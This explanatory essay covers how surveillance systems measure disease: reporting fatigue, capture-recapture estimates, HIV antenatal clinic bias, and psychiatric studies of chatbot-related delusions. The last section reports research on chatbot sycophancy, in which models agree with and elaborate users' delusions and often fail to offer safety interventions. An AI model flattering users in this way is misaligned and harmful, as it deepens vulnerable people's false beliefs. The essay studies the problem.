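
For skin disease, both adjustments turned a fall into a rise, but neither is very reliable. Although doctors joined at different times, their length of membership was still closely correlated with the calendar year, so the first adjustment could not precisely separate reporting fatigue from a real fall in disease. The second discarded two-thirds of the dermatologists' cases and 87% of the chest physicians'. A new network could make fatigue easier to distinguish by recruiting reporters in waves and comparing newcomers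 with veterans in the same year.

In *Improving trends estimates for specific work-related ill-health conditions*, Gittins, Carder and colleagues (2023) later adjusted for false nil returns, using reports up to 2019 and a model that allows for more zeros than the other counts would predict. They estimated the probability that each nil return was false and weighted the data accordingly. The estimated annual decline in skin disease shrank only slightly, from 3.7% to 3.2%. False nil returns are therefore less likely to explain the whole decline, although doctors who report only some of their cases could still have contributed to it. The adjustment made less difference for rarer conditions, for which a larger share of nil returns are true.

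Trends can differ between groups of doctors for reasons other than fatigue. From 1999 to 2005, reports of occupational asthma barely changed among core chest physicians (−0.4% a year), but fell by 13% a year among sample chest physicians and by 12% among occupational physicians. Core reporters were more likely to work in specialist centres, where a waiting list can keep the clinic full even as the disease becomes less common. Occupational physicians mostly serve large employers, who may have done more to prevent asthma. THOR's researchers thought the true trend for work-related disease might lie between the hospital and workplace figures.

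### Deciding whether work caused the illness

THOR asks doctors to report a case if they think work is more likely than not to have caused the illness. The organisers offer guidance but have avoided strict criteria, because these might put doctors off taking part.

Even a doctor who applies this rule perfectly can produce the wrong total. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 people develop asthma, but 150 in every 10,000 workers exposed to a certain chemical do. The chemical caused 50 of those 150 cases, so any given case probably had another cause. A doctor who knew only these figures would report none of them. If 300 in every 10,000 exposed workers developed asthma, the chemical would have caused 200 of the cases, and the doctor would report all 300.

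Evidence about the individual patient can reduce these errors. Some chest clinics can have a patient inhale the suspected substance under controlled conditions and see how the airways react. A psychiatrist has no comparable test for whether a chatbot caused a delusion.

Researchers can also test whether different reporters would reach the same diagnosis. *Agreement in diagnosing occupational asthma by occupational and respiratory physicians* (2010) describes an experiment in which 104 doctors read summaries of possible cases and rated the likelihood of occupational asthma from 0% to 100%. When the summaries included test results, occupational physicians gave an average score of 46% and chest physicians 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual characteristics mattered more than specialty. Doctors who had registered in 1986 or later were more likely to diagnose occupational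 asthma, and men were several times as likely as women to diagnose it. A change in who reports could therefore change the number of cases reported. The similar averages do not show that either specialty was right, because both could share a mistaken belief about a cause.

Attribution is much easier when a disease has only one cause. Silicosis is a lung disease caused by inhaling crystalline silica, so the doctor only has to find out where the patient inhaled it. SWORD received about nine reports of silicosis a year from 1996 to 2017 and about 16 a year from 2018 to 2024. Recent cases included people under 35, among them workers who cut kitchen worktops from engineered stone, which can contain more than 90% silica. But van Tongeren attributes part of the latest increase among worktop makers to doctors who encouraged patients' colleagues to be examined. The reports revealed a real hazard, but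 their increase does not measure how fast silicosis was becoming more common.

### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Even if every paediatrician returned every card, the BPSU would miss children whom no paediatrician sees, such as older children who go to specialists for adults and children who die before they reach hospital. Epidemiologists can estimate the number of missing cases by capture-recapture, a method that biologists first used to count wild animals.

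Suppose paediatricians report 60 cases of a disease and laboratories report 40, with 12 cases on both lists. The paediatricians have found 12 of the laboratories' 40 cases, or 30%. If they have also found 30% of all cases, then their 60 cases are 30% of the total, which must be 200. The general formula is:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

The estimated total here is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different people (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither.

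Knowles and colleagues set out four assumptions behind the method. Researchers must be able to match the same person across lists, and nobody may enter or leave the population during the study. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and being on one list must not affect a person's chance of being on the other.

Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If researchers recognised only nine of the 12 shared cases, they would estimate 267. Protecting privacy makes this matching harder, because THOR collects no names to compare with another list. Mistaken diagnoses can also inflate the estimate. If 15 of the paediatricians' 60 reports were wrong, and none of those 15 were on the laboratories' list, the correct calculation would be 45 × 40 ÷ 12 = 150.

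The lists must also cover the same population. In the ADHD study, doctors reported 614 eligible young people but none through both schemes, probably because paediatricians and psychiatrists were looking after different patients. With no overlap, the formula for estimating the total number of patients would require division by zero.

Conspicuous cases cause the opposite error. Suppose the true number of cases is 200, and 40 are severe enough to attract attention. Both lists are more likely to include those 40 than the other 160.

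| | True cases | List A | List B | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 |
| Inconspicuous | 160 | 30 | 16 | 3 | 160 |
| All cases together | 200 | 60 | 40 | 21 | about 114 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 21 cases instead of 12, so the estimate falls to 114. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer if the researchers know which feature makes a case conspicuous and have recorded it. In a BPSU study of severe food allergy, newspapers were more likely to pick up the most severe cases. Two databases of AI incidents that both draw on news reports would probably overlap too much, because both would tend to include the most conspicuous cases.

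A third list can reveal the problem even if nobody recorded how conspicuous each case was. Suppose hospital records contain a random half of the 200 cases. Of these 100, 10 are on both list A and list B, 20 are only on A, 10 are only on B and 60 are on neither. The odds of being on list B are therefore three times as high for cases on list A (10 to 20) as for the rest (10 to 60).

Researchers can use this ratio to correct the original estimate. List B includes 21 of the 60 cases on list A, so the odds that it includes a list A case are 21 to 39. For cases that are not on list A, the odds should be a third of that, or 7 to 39. List B has 19 such cases, which implies that about 106 others are on neither list (19 × 39 ÷ 7). Adding the 79 people who are on at least one list gives 185, much closer to the true total of 200. The correction would fail if the hospital records also favoured conspicuous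 cases, because all three lists would then tend to miss the same people.

In practice, the BPSU's researchers have seldom found suitable lists. Of the 59 BPSU studies that Knowles and colleagues reviewed, 38 used at least one additional source, but only six attempted capture-recapture. The most successful was a study of children born with cataracts, which used eye specialists as the second source and estimated that the two sources together had missed 8% of cases.

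In a study of diabetes in children under five, a third source showed that doctors and specialist nurses were each less likely to report a child the other had already reported. They apparently knew about each other's reports and were avoiding duplicates, which would have made an estimate based on their two lists too high. Eye specialists and paediatricians seem to have coordinated similarly in a study of childhood blindness. The researchers decided that this invalidated their capture-recapture estimate, although the coordination also seems to have helped them find more cases than expected. Knowles and colleagues concluded that using extra sources to find more cases may be more feasible than looking for a source independent enough to estimate how many are missing.

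## HIV testing in antenatal clinics: measuring and correcting a biased sample

HIV researchers eventually obtained an independent source good enough to check their own data, which the BPSU's researchers usually lacked. From the late 1980s, countries with large HIV epidemics estimated the size of those epidemics mainly by testing pregnant women at selected clinics. After 2000, survey teams also began testing people in randomly chosen households, so epidemiologists could see how far off the clinic figures had been and correct them.

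### Why countries tested pregnant women

Antenatal clinics take blood from pregnant women for routine tests. Every year or two, staff at the sentinel clinics removed the names from the samples and had the leftover blood tested for HIV. The results therefore did not depend on who was willing to ask for an HIV test. Gouws, Mishra and Fowler (2008), in *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys and antenatal clinic*, report that more than 115 countries have used the method and that sub-Saharan Africa had more than 600 regular sites by 2006.

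Clinics identify cases by laboratory test, so recognition bias hardly arises and the main problem is selection bias. The method assumed that prevalence, the share of people infected at a given time, was about the same among women at the clinics as among all men and women aged 15 to 49. *Reducing uncertainties in global HIV prevalence estimates* (Dzekedzeke and Fylkesnes, 2006) reports that this assumption came from community studies in sub-Saharan Africa. The paper's own check in Zambia supported the assumption. For 2001–2002, the clinic data implied a national prevalence of 16.9%, and a household survey found 15.6%.

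### Five steps from the population to the sample

A woman enters the sample only if she is sexually active, able to conceive, pregnant, and attending a clinic the organisers have chosen. Each condition excludes people whose risk of HIV may differ from hers.

| Condition | Who is missing | Likely effect on the clinic figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually active | Women who have never had sex | Too high, especially for teenagers |
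| Fertile | Women whom HIV has made less likely to conceive | Too low |
| Pregnant | Women who use contraception or want no more children | Either direction |
| Attending a public clinic | Women who use private clinics or get no care | Often too high, but varies |
| Clinic chosen as a site | Women in remote areas | Too high |

The sample also contains no men. In most African countries this makes the figure too high for adults as a whole, because women there are more likely than men to have HIV. In India it makes the figure too low.

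*Comparison of HIV prevalence estimates from antenatal care surveillance and population-based surveys* (Montana, Mishra and Hong, 2008) provides evidence on several of these steps from five African countries. In Malawi's household survey, 10.4% of women who had given birth in the previous three years had HIV, compared with 16.6% of other women. Lower fertility among infected women would produce such a gap, although the two groups also differ in age. In Ethiopia, 3.7% of recent mothers who had received antenatal care had HIV. The survey's figures imply a prevalence of about 1% among the nearly three-quarters of recent mothers who had received none.

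These biases can cancel out. In Tanzania, HIV prevalence was 8.7% at the clinics and 8.6% among surveyed women who lived nearby. But among women aged 15 to 24, it was 7.4% at the clinics and only 2.6% in the survey, probably because the survey included many young women who were not yet sexually active and so had no reason to visit an antenatal clinic. Among women aged 35 to 49, it was 6.7% at the clinics and 13.2% in the survey. The close overall match therefore depended on the mix of ages at the clinics, and could disappear if women began having children later.

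### How far the clinics were off

To separate the effect of location from the other biases, Montana and colleagues mapped the sentinel clinics and picked out the survey participants who lived within 15 km of one.

| HIV prevalence | Antenatal clinics | Women near a clinic (survey) | All women (survey) | All adults (survey) | All adults ÷ clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 5.3% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.26 |
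| Kenya | 9.4% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 0.71 |
| Malawi | 16.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 11.8% | 0.70 |
| Tanzania | 8.7% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 0.80 |
| Uganda | 6.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 6.4% | 1.07 |

In Ethiopia, most of the gap comes from where the clinics were. Prevalence was 9.5% at urban clinics and 2.2% at rural ones, so the clinic average of 5.3% implies that about 42% of the women tested were at urban sites, whereas the survey's figures imply that only about 17% of Ethiopian women lived in urban areas. Weighting the clinic results by population, as the influenza networks do, would lower the average to about 3.4%, still well above the survey's 1.9%. *Improved data, methods and tools for the 2007 HIV and AIDS estimates* offers a likely reason: urban sites were mostly in the larger towns, and rural sites left out the remotest areas.

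Uganda is the exception, because its clinics found less HIV than the survey did. The gap was largest among women aged 35 to 49, whose HIV prevalence was 4.0% at the clinics and 10.1% among survey participants living nearby. Uganda's epidemic was older and had levelled off, so perhaps more of the infected women had reached an age at which few become pregnant. If so, the direction of the bias can change as an epidemic ages.

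Gouws and colleagues made a similar comparison in 26 countries, 24 in sub-Saharan Africa and two in the Caribbean. They used a smooth curve fitted to many years of clinic results rather than the results from a single year. The median ratio of survey prevalence to clinic prevalence was 0.82 in urban areas and 0.81 in rural areas. They therefore recommended that countries without a survey multiply their clinic figures by about 0.8. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, had previously reduced clinic figures this way only for rural areas.

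Some countries are far from the median. In towns in Chad, the survey found 7.0% and the clinic data implied 4.9%, a ratio of 1.43. In the rural Central African Republic, the figures were 4.7% and 15.4%, a ratio of 0.31, so even the corrected clinic figure was more than twice the survey's. Multiplying the urban clinic figures by 0.82 brings them closer to the survey in 19 of the 26 countries but further from it in the other seven. In Malawi, for example, the urban clinic figure of 18.4% almost exactly matched the survey, and the correction lowers it to 15.2%. Gouws and colleagues tested the factor on the same countries they had derived it from, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

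A correction factor borrowed from elsewhere can make an estimate less accurate. *Comparison of HIV Prevalence Estimates for Zimbabwe from Antenatal Clinic Surveillance* (Gonese, Dzangare and colleagues, 2010) found a prevalence of 17.9% at the clinics in 2006 and 18.1% among adults in the household survey. Multiplying the clinic figure by 0.8 would have lowered it to 14.3%, much further from the survey figure.

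### Correcting the level and trusting the trend

A country with its own survey can calculate its own correction factor instead of using the average one. It divides the survey's prevalence by the clinics' prevalence in the same year, then multiplies the clinic figures for other years by this ratio. Surveys are too expensive to repeat often, so the country relies on the corrected clinic figures to track how prevalence changes.

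Suppose the clinics find 12% and the survey 8%. The ratio is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67. If the clinic figure falls to 9% five years later, the corrected estimate is 6%. That estimate is right only if the ratio has stayed the same. If the programme has added rural clinics, where HIV is less common, the clinic figure might fall to 9% even though prevalence in the population is still 8%.

| | Year of the survey | Five years later, stable bias | Five years later, changed bias |
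|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic prevalence | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| True prevalence | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| True ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Corrected estimate | 8% | 6% | 6% |

A biased set of sentinel sites can therefore track a trend accurately as long as its bias is stable. The clinic data are identical in the last two columns, so they cannot show whether the bias is stable. A second household survey could distinguish the two cases, because it would find about 6% in one and 8% in the other.

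Organisers can keep new sites from creating a false decline by calculating the trend only from clinics that have taken part throughout. But the patients at those clinics may still change. Rice, Bätzing-Feigenbaum and colleagues (2007), in *Population and antenatal-based HIV prevalence estimates in a high contracepting female population*, studied a rural part of South Africa where contraception was common and fertility was falling, so the women who became pregnant could differ from those of a few years earlier. Gouws and colleagues warned that wider access to HIV treatment might also change who attended antenatal clinics, and recommended updating the correction factor regularly.

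Assuming that the bias is stable also requires specifying what stays constant. If a clinic figure of 12% is corrected to 8%, and the clinic figure then falls to 6%, a constant ratio gives a corrected estimate of 4%, but a constant gap of four percentage points gives 2%. Gouws and colleagues tried a third rule, the probit transformation, which converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve and moves it by a fixed distance. The distance that turns 12% into 8% turns 6% into 3.7% and 30% into 22.5%, so the correction is proportionally smaller where HIV is common. This matches the pattern they saw across countries, and the probit rule fitted the surveys slightly better than a constant ratio did.

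### How India's estimate fell by more than half

UNAIDS estimated that 5.7 million people in India had HIV in 2005, more than in any other country, with a plausible range of 3.4 to 9.4 million. In July 2007 the Indian government published a new estimate of 2.47 million for 2006, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1 million and an adult prevalence of 0.36%. Statisticians also applied the new method to earlier years and got 2.54 million for 2005, so almost all of the reduction came from correcting the old figure rather than from a fall in infections.

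India's National Family Health Survey of 2005–2006 had tested more than 100,000 people in their homes, and the number of sentinel sites had grown from 703 to 1,122. The National Institute of Medical Statistics and NACO's *India HIV Estimates-2006*, the official technical report, explains how statisticians combined the new data. They first lowered the antenatal figures to match the survey's results for women. They then used the survey's ratios between men and women and between urban and rural areas to estimate prevalence in the rest of the general population. Finally, they added groups at higher risk that a household survey tends to miss, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs.

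The correction differed greatly between states. In Andhra Pradesh, the clinic figure was 1.35% and the survey found 0.76% among women, a ratio of 0.56. In neighbouring Tamil Nadu, the figures were 0.45% and 0.40%, a ratio of 0.89.

UNAIDS's *2.5 million people living with HIV in India* (2007) attributes the revision to the survey, the extra sites and better methods, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Perkins, Khan and Subramanian credit mainly the survey in *Patterns and Distribution of HIV among Adult Men and Women in India* (2009). The correction method supports their view, because in states with their own survey results, statisticians scaled the antenatal figure to match the survey, so extra antenatal sites could hardly affect the estimated level of HIV there. Those sites mattered more in states without a separate survey result, and extra sites for high-risk groups improved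 the figures for those groups.

However, much of the old overestimate came from how the previous method handled sexually transmitted infections, not from antenatal clinics. The method assumed that about 6% of adults caught such an infection each year, and that HIV was as common among them as among patients at sentinel clinics for these infections. Those clinics were mostly in large hospitals that received advanced cases from elsewhere. In Andhra Pradesh, 22.8% of their patients had HIV, and these assumptions alone added 541,066 people to the state's estimate, or 37% of the total.

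Shortly before the revision, *Is the HIV burden in India being overestimated?* (Dandona, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2006) examined the four states with the most infections. The official total for adults there was 3.69 million in 2005, but applying the antenatal figures directly to the population gave about 2.1 million. The revised figures for 2006 imply about 1.37 million adults in the same states. Dropping the number added from clinics for sexually transmitted infections therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the reduction. The rest comes from the survey correction, the new sites, smaller changes in method and a year's change in the epidemic, which the published figures do not separate.

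The same team had found why the antenatal figures were also too high in Guntur, a district of Andhra Pradesh. For *A population-based study of human immunodeficiency virus in south India* (2006), they tested 12,617 people there, 91% of those they had sampled. They estimated that 45,942 adults in the district had HIV, whereas the official method gave 112,635. Only about a fifth of recently pregnant women had used the large public hospitals that served as sentinel sites. Of the women who had used them, 3.6% had HIV, compared with 1.1% of those who had not. Poverty explained part of this difference, but the gap remained large among women with similar living standards. Private doctors were also referring women with known or suspected HIV to the public hospitals.

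Referrals could inflate the figures of a psychiatric clinic known for its interest in chatbots in the same way.

Changes in referral could also have distorted India's trend. The statisticians estimated that adult prevalence fell from 0.45% in 2002 to 0.36% in 2006, assuming that the correction factors stayed constant over that period. If private doctors had become more willing to treat HIV patients in those years, the clinic figures could have fallen even if prevalence in the population had not changed. Nobody could test the assumption because there had been only one national survey.

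UNAIDS and WHO's *AIDS epidemic update* (2007) also lowered the global estimate, from 39.5 million the previous year to 33.2 million, and named the reassessment of India as the biggest single reason. It warned readers not to treat the reduction as a decline in the epidemic.

### Errors in the household surveys

A correction is only as good as the survey behind it, and some people refuse a blood test or are away when the survey team calls. Their effect depends on how many there are and how much their prevalence differs:

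true prevalence = (share tested × prevalence among them) + (share not tested × prevalence among them)

In the earlier example, suppose the survey tested 80% of its sample and found that 8% of those tested had HIV. If HIV is twice as common among the untested 20%, the true prevalence is 9.6% (0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 16%). The correct ratio is then 0.8 instead of 0.67, and every estimate corrected using 0.67 is too low.

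Gouws and colleagues cite a study of surveys in 14 countries which found that such errors were usually small. But in Malawi's Lilongwe district the response rate was only 38%, and adjusting for non-response raised the national figure from 11.8% to 12.7%. India's survey tested 85% of eligible women and 78% of eligible men, but no one in the state of Nagaland, where local opposition prevented testing. Household surveys also leave out people in barracks, hostels, brothels and prisons. These omissions matter more in a country like India, where infections are concentrated in small groups, than in one where HIV is common in the general population.

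Surveys also measure rare conditions imprecisely. Of the roughly 100,000 Indians whose results Perkins and colleagues analysed, about 274 had HIV, and only 21 of those lived in Tamil Nadu. A few more or fewer cases there would have noticeably changed the state's correction factor. If an AI system harmed 1 in 10,000 people, a survey of the same size would include only about ten of them and would have to rely on their own accounts.

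### From sentinel samples to routine tests

As treatment to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies became available, antenatal clinics began offering every patient an HIV test. Many countries have since used these routine results instead of special rounds of anonymous testing. The data arrive all year from many more clinics, and an infected woman learns her result and can receive treatment, which anonymous testing did not allow.

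The Guntur study shows how far HIV prevalence among women tested at an antenatal clinic can exceed prevalence among women in the wider district. In 2003, the sentinel round at the city's antenatal clinic found HIV in 15 of 400 women, or 3.75%, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. Routine testing of 8,870 women at the same clinic gave 3.07%, with a margin of less than half a point. But prevalence among all women in the district was only 1.7%. The larger sample made the clinic estimate more precise but did not correct the bias, because the women tested there were not representative of the district.

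Adding the other clinics would have helped much more. The survey's figures imply that about 1.6% of all recently pregnant women in Guntur had HIV, close to the rate among women in general. Most of the bias there came from the choice of hospitals, and data from every clinic, including private ones, could remove that part of it. Such data would still exclude women who were not pregnant and all men.

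Routine testing also misses some women whom anonymous testing would have counted, because they decline the test or because the clinic runs out of test kits or keeps poor records. At the Guntur clinic, about 14% of new patients did not receive the testing service. Women who already know that they have HIV may see no reason to test again, and if staff leave them out of the count, the clinic's prevalence figure will be too low. A country that switches to routine data therefore needs to run both systems side by side for a time, or run another household survey, before it can interpret a change in the figures as a change in the epidemic.

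## Psychiatric services and chatbot-related delusions

Psychiatrists have no agreed way to decide which patients a chatbot has harmed, whereas antenatal clinics identified HIV cases with a blood test. Psychiatrists also disagree about how often the chatbot is to blame.

Most reported cases begin with ordinary use. Over weeks or months the user mentions an unusual idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates on it, and the user becomes more certain. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes three common themes: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a belief that the chatbot is conscious or godlike, and a romance that the user thinks the chatbot returns. It attributes much of this to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that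 match what they already believe. In an earlier test that Au Yeung helped run, every model reinforced a simulated user's delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one.

### A harm without an agreed diagnosis

The condition is popularly called "AI psychosis", although most of the patients have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered speech that psychosis often involves. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues say that making it one would make doctors more likely to ask about chatbots and let researchers count cases in the same way. They also give reasons to wait. Existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already describe these patients, with the chatbot as one source of stress among others. The name implies a cause that nobody has established, and it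 leaves out people whose chatbot use worsens an eating disorder or feeds a compulsive need for reassurance. Publicity could also lead more people to interpret their experiences as "AI psychosis" and see a doctor, even if no more people were falling ill.

Surveillance can start without a diagnosis. As in the British Zika study, a psychiatric site could report every patient who has new or worsening delusions and has recently used a chatbot heavily, and leave researchers to investigate the cause. This case definition would include some patients whom the chatbot had not harmed, but clinics could probably apply it more consistently than one that required them to judge the cause.

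Even trained raters find it difficult to identify delusions and new mental illness from accounts of chatbot use. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians read 185 accounts of harm that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.52 on whether the person had delusions and 0.35 on whether a new mental illness had begun. Researchers most need the second judgement to tell whether chatbots can make healthy people ill.

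### Three explanations for the same patient

A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might worsen an illness that would have developed anyway. Or someone who is already ill might build the chatbot into their delusions, as patients have done with earlier technologies, without becoming sicker because of it.

A single case rarely shows whether a chatbot caused a patient's delusions. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold, a mild fever and a racing heart, and had not slept for a week, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness too. *Substance-induced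 manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot had backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had set off the episode.

The order of events can sometimes rule out one explanation. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, so the chatbot could hardly have started the illness, though it may have slowed his recovery. In the girl's case the chatbot came first, but this is weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because early psychosis may itself lead someone to confide in a chatbot.

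Many such patients will also appear by coincidence. Suppose 300 people in a region develop psychosis for the first time each year, and 40% of people their age use chatbots. Even if chatbots were harmless, about 120 of the new patients would be users, and some of them would have delusions about chatbots. To detect an effect, researchers would have to show that chatbot use was more common among the 300 than among similar people who had stayed well.

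### What a search of ten million notes could find

The Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region provide hospital, outpatient and emergency care to a population of about 1.4 million. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the 10.7 million notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with these services between September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and June 2025. They used 22 search terms: "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each that ChatGPT had suggested.

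The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, resolved disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The other 16 fell into smaller categories such as mania and obsessions.

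About one in 1,400 of the 53,974 patients had a record of possible harm, and about one in 4,900 had a record of possible harm involving delusions. These figures do not give the rate of harm among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots, and the search could have missed harmed patients at several points.

| Stage | Number remaining | Who is lost before the next stage |
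|---|---|---|
| Residents of the region | about 1.4 million | People who never reach its psychiatric services |
| Patients | 53,974 | Patients who were not asked and did not mention a chatbot, or whose notes used other words |
| Patients whose notes contain a search term | 126 | Patients whose notes say too little to suggest harm |
| Patients with possible harm | 38 | |

An American survey gives some idea of how many cases are missed because the person never reaches care. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figures imply that only about 30% of these users had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. Most of them were presumably not seriously ill, and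 people with severe delusions are more likely to end up in care, sometimes against their will. But someone whose delusions cost them a job or a marriage without leading to a crisis could easily be missing from the records.

Patients in care may not mention chatbots either. In the same survey, 63% of users had told nobody that they asked chatbots for this kind of advice, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. The Danish staff did not question patients systematically, so a note that doesn't mention chatbots could mean that the patient never used one, that nobody asked, or that the doctor heard about it and thought it too trivial to write down.

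The search also missed cases because ChatGPT was the only product among its search terms. A Danish note about Gemini or Replika would have turned up only if its author had also written "chatbot" or a variant. About a third of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed did not identify ChatGPT as the chatbot involved.

The researchers may also have counted too many patients. Their instructions covered both chatbots that stimulate delusions and chatbots that are only the object of them, so the 11 patients may include some who would have been just as ill without a chatbot. The researchers couldn't identify these patients from the notes, which don't show what would have happened to each patient without a chatbot. Olsen and colleagues say that their findings are not evidence of a causal effect.

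That caution was lost when the study entered a public incident database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into AI incidents. The monitor recorded the whole study as one incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, with an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use had "directly led" to worsening mental illness. A count of the monitor's entries therefore gives these 38 patients the same weight as an incident that injured one person.

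### Why the Danish count rose

Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent during the study. In *New research*, Aarhus University's statement about the findings, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He also thinks the study found only a small fraction of cases. If he is right, staff were missing most cases, so greater awareness alone could have raised the count several times over.

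Chatbot use was also growing. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) takes its figure from a British Psychological Society poll that asked 197 practitioners about the previous 12 months. The figure describes their patients and probably rests more on memory than on records, but few illnesses are linked to an exposure that grows so quickly.

The chatbots also changed. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. The Danish search ended in June, too soon to show much of any effect from the update. In the accounts sent to the Human Line Project, harm was most often reported to have begun between April and September 2025. But the group only began collecting accounts in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent events.

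In the Danish notes, Olsen and colleagues also identified 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. These cases allow a partial check, because if staff had merely become more familiar with chatbots, notes about harmless and harmful use should have increased at a similar pace. A faster rise in notes about harmful use would be more worrying, though it could also mean that staff had read about AI psychosis in the news and started to look for it.

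### An American study with comparison groups

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients who had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI, and divided them into three groups.

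| Role of AI in the notes | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Bergson's co-author Julia Sheffield, a psychologist, told Psychiatric News that such people are looking for an explanation of confusing new experiences, and a chatbot will supply one (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). This is plausible, but doctors may also search harder for a trigger in a first episode than in a patient who has had schizophrenia for 20 years. If so, they would record more chatbot use among first-episode patients even if it were equally harmful to both groups.

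Comparing the study's groups cannot show whether chatbots make psychosis more likely, because every patient had both a psychotic disorder and a mention of AI in the notes. The study had no group of unexposed patients or of users who had stayed well.

The study offers some evidence on the three explanations. Two raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and was the object of the delusions in six. They judged that it had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. A first psychotic episode is often not a patient's first mental illness. Sixteen of the 28 patients had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five of the 17 first-episode patients must have been. The raters also had a category for delusions that patient and chatbot develop together through dialogue, but they put nobody in it. Au Yeung and colleagues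 regard this joint construction as one of the most novel features of the reported cases, but clinical notes probably contain too little of the conversations to reveal it.

Morrin and colleagues' raters suspected a new mental illness in 45% of the accounts people sent to a support group, and only 32% of the accounts mentioned an earlier one. The second figure is misleadingly low because about half the accounts came from relatives, partners and friends, whose form did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8% had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, which every patient in the Vanderbilt study had. The two sources cover different parts of the problem, and neither is representative of chatbot users in general.

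Patients judged to have been harmed made up 0.013% of those in mental health care at Vanderbilt, while patients with delusions made up 0.020% of those in the Danish service. The similarity means little because the two services may treat very different people and the researchers used different search terms and criteria. Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but their figure covers patients over three years, so it cannot confirm a weekly rate among users.

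According to Psychiatric News, Vanderbilt's clinicians began the study after they noticed more patients with delusions related to AI, so its rate may be higher than a typical hospital's.

### Why surveys of clinicians give different answers

Clinicians' reports sound much more alarming than a rate of one patient in several thousand. In the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* (2026), 15% of psychologists said their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. The association surveyed a random sample of licensed US psychologists in April 2026 and received 1,242 replies.

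The 15% is a share of the psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, not of all 1,242 respondents. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes this group as those whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship. The association's release does not give the group's size, but about 77% of all respondents said that their patients were using AI, so the 15% represents at most about 12% of the whole sample.

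The figure is also a share of psychologists, which can be far higher than the share of patients affected. Suppose 100 psychologists each have 40 patients who use chatbots, and 15 of the psychologists each have one patient with delusions. Then 15% of the psychologists have seen a case, but only 15 of the 4,000 patients, or about 0.4%, have delusions. "Distorted thinking" is also much broader than delusions, since therapists use the term for common habits of thought such as assuming the worst.

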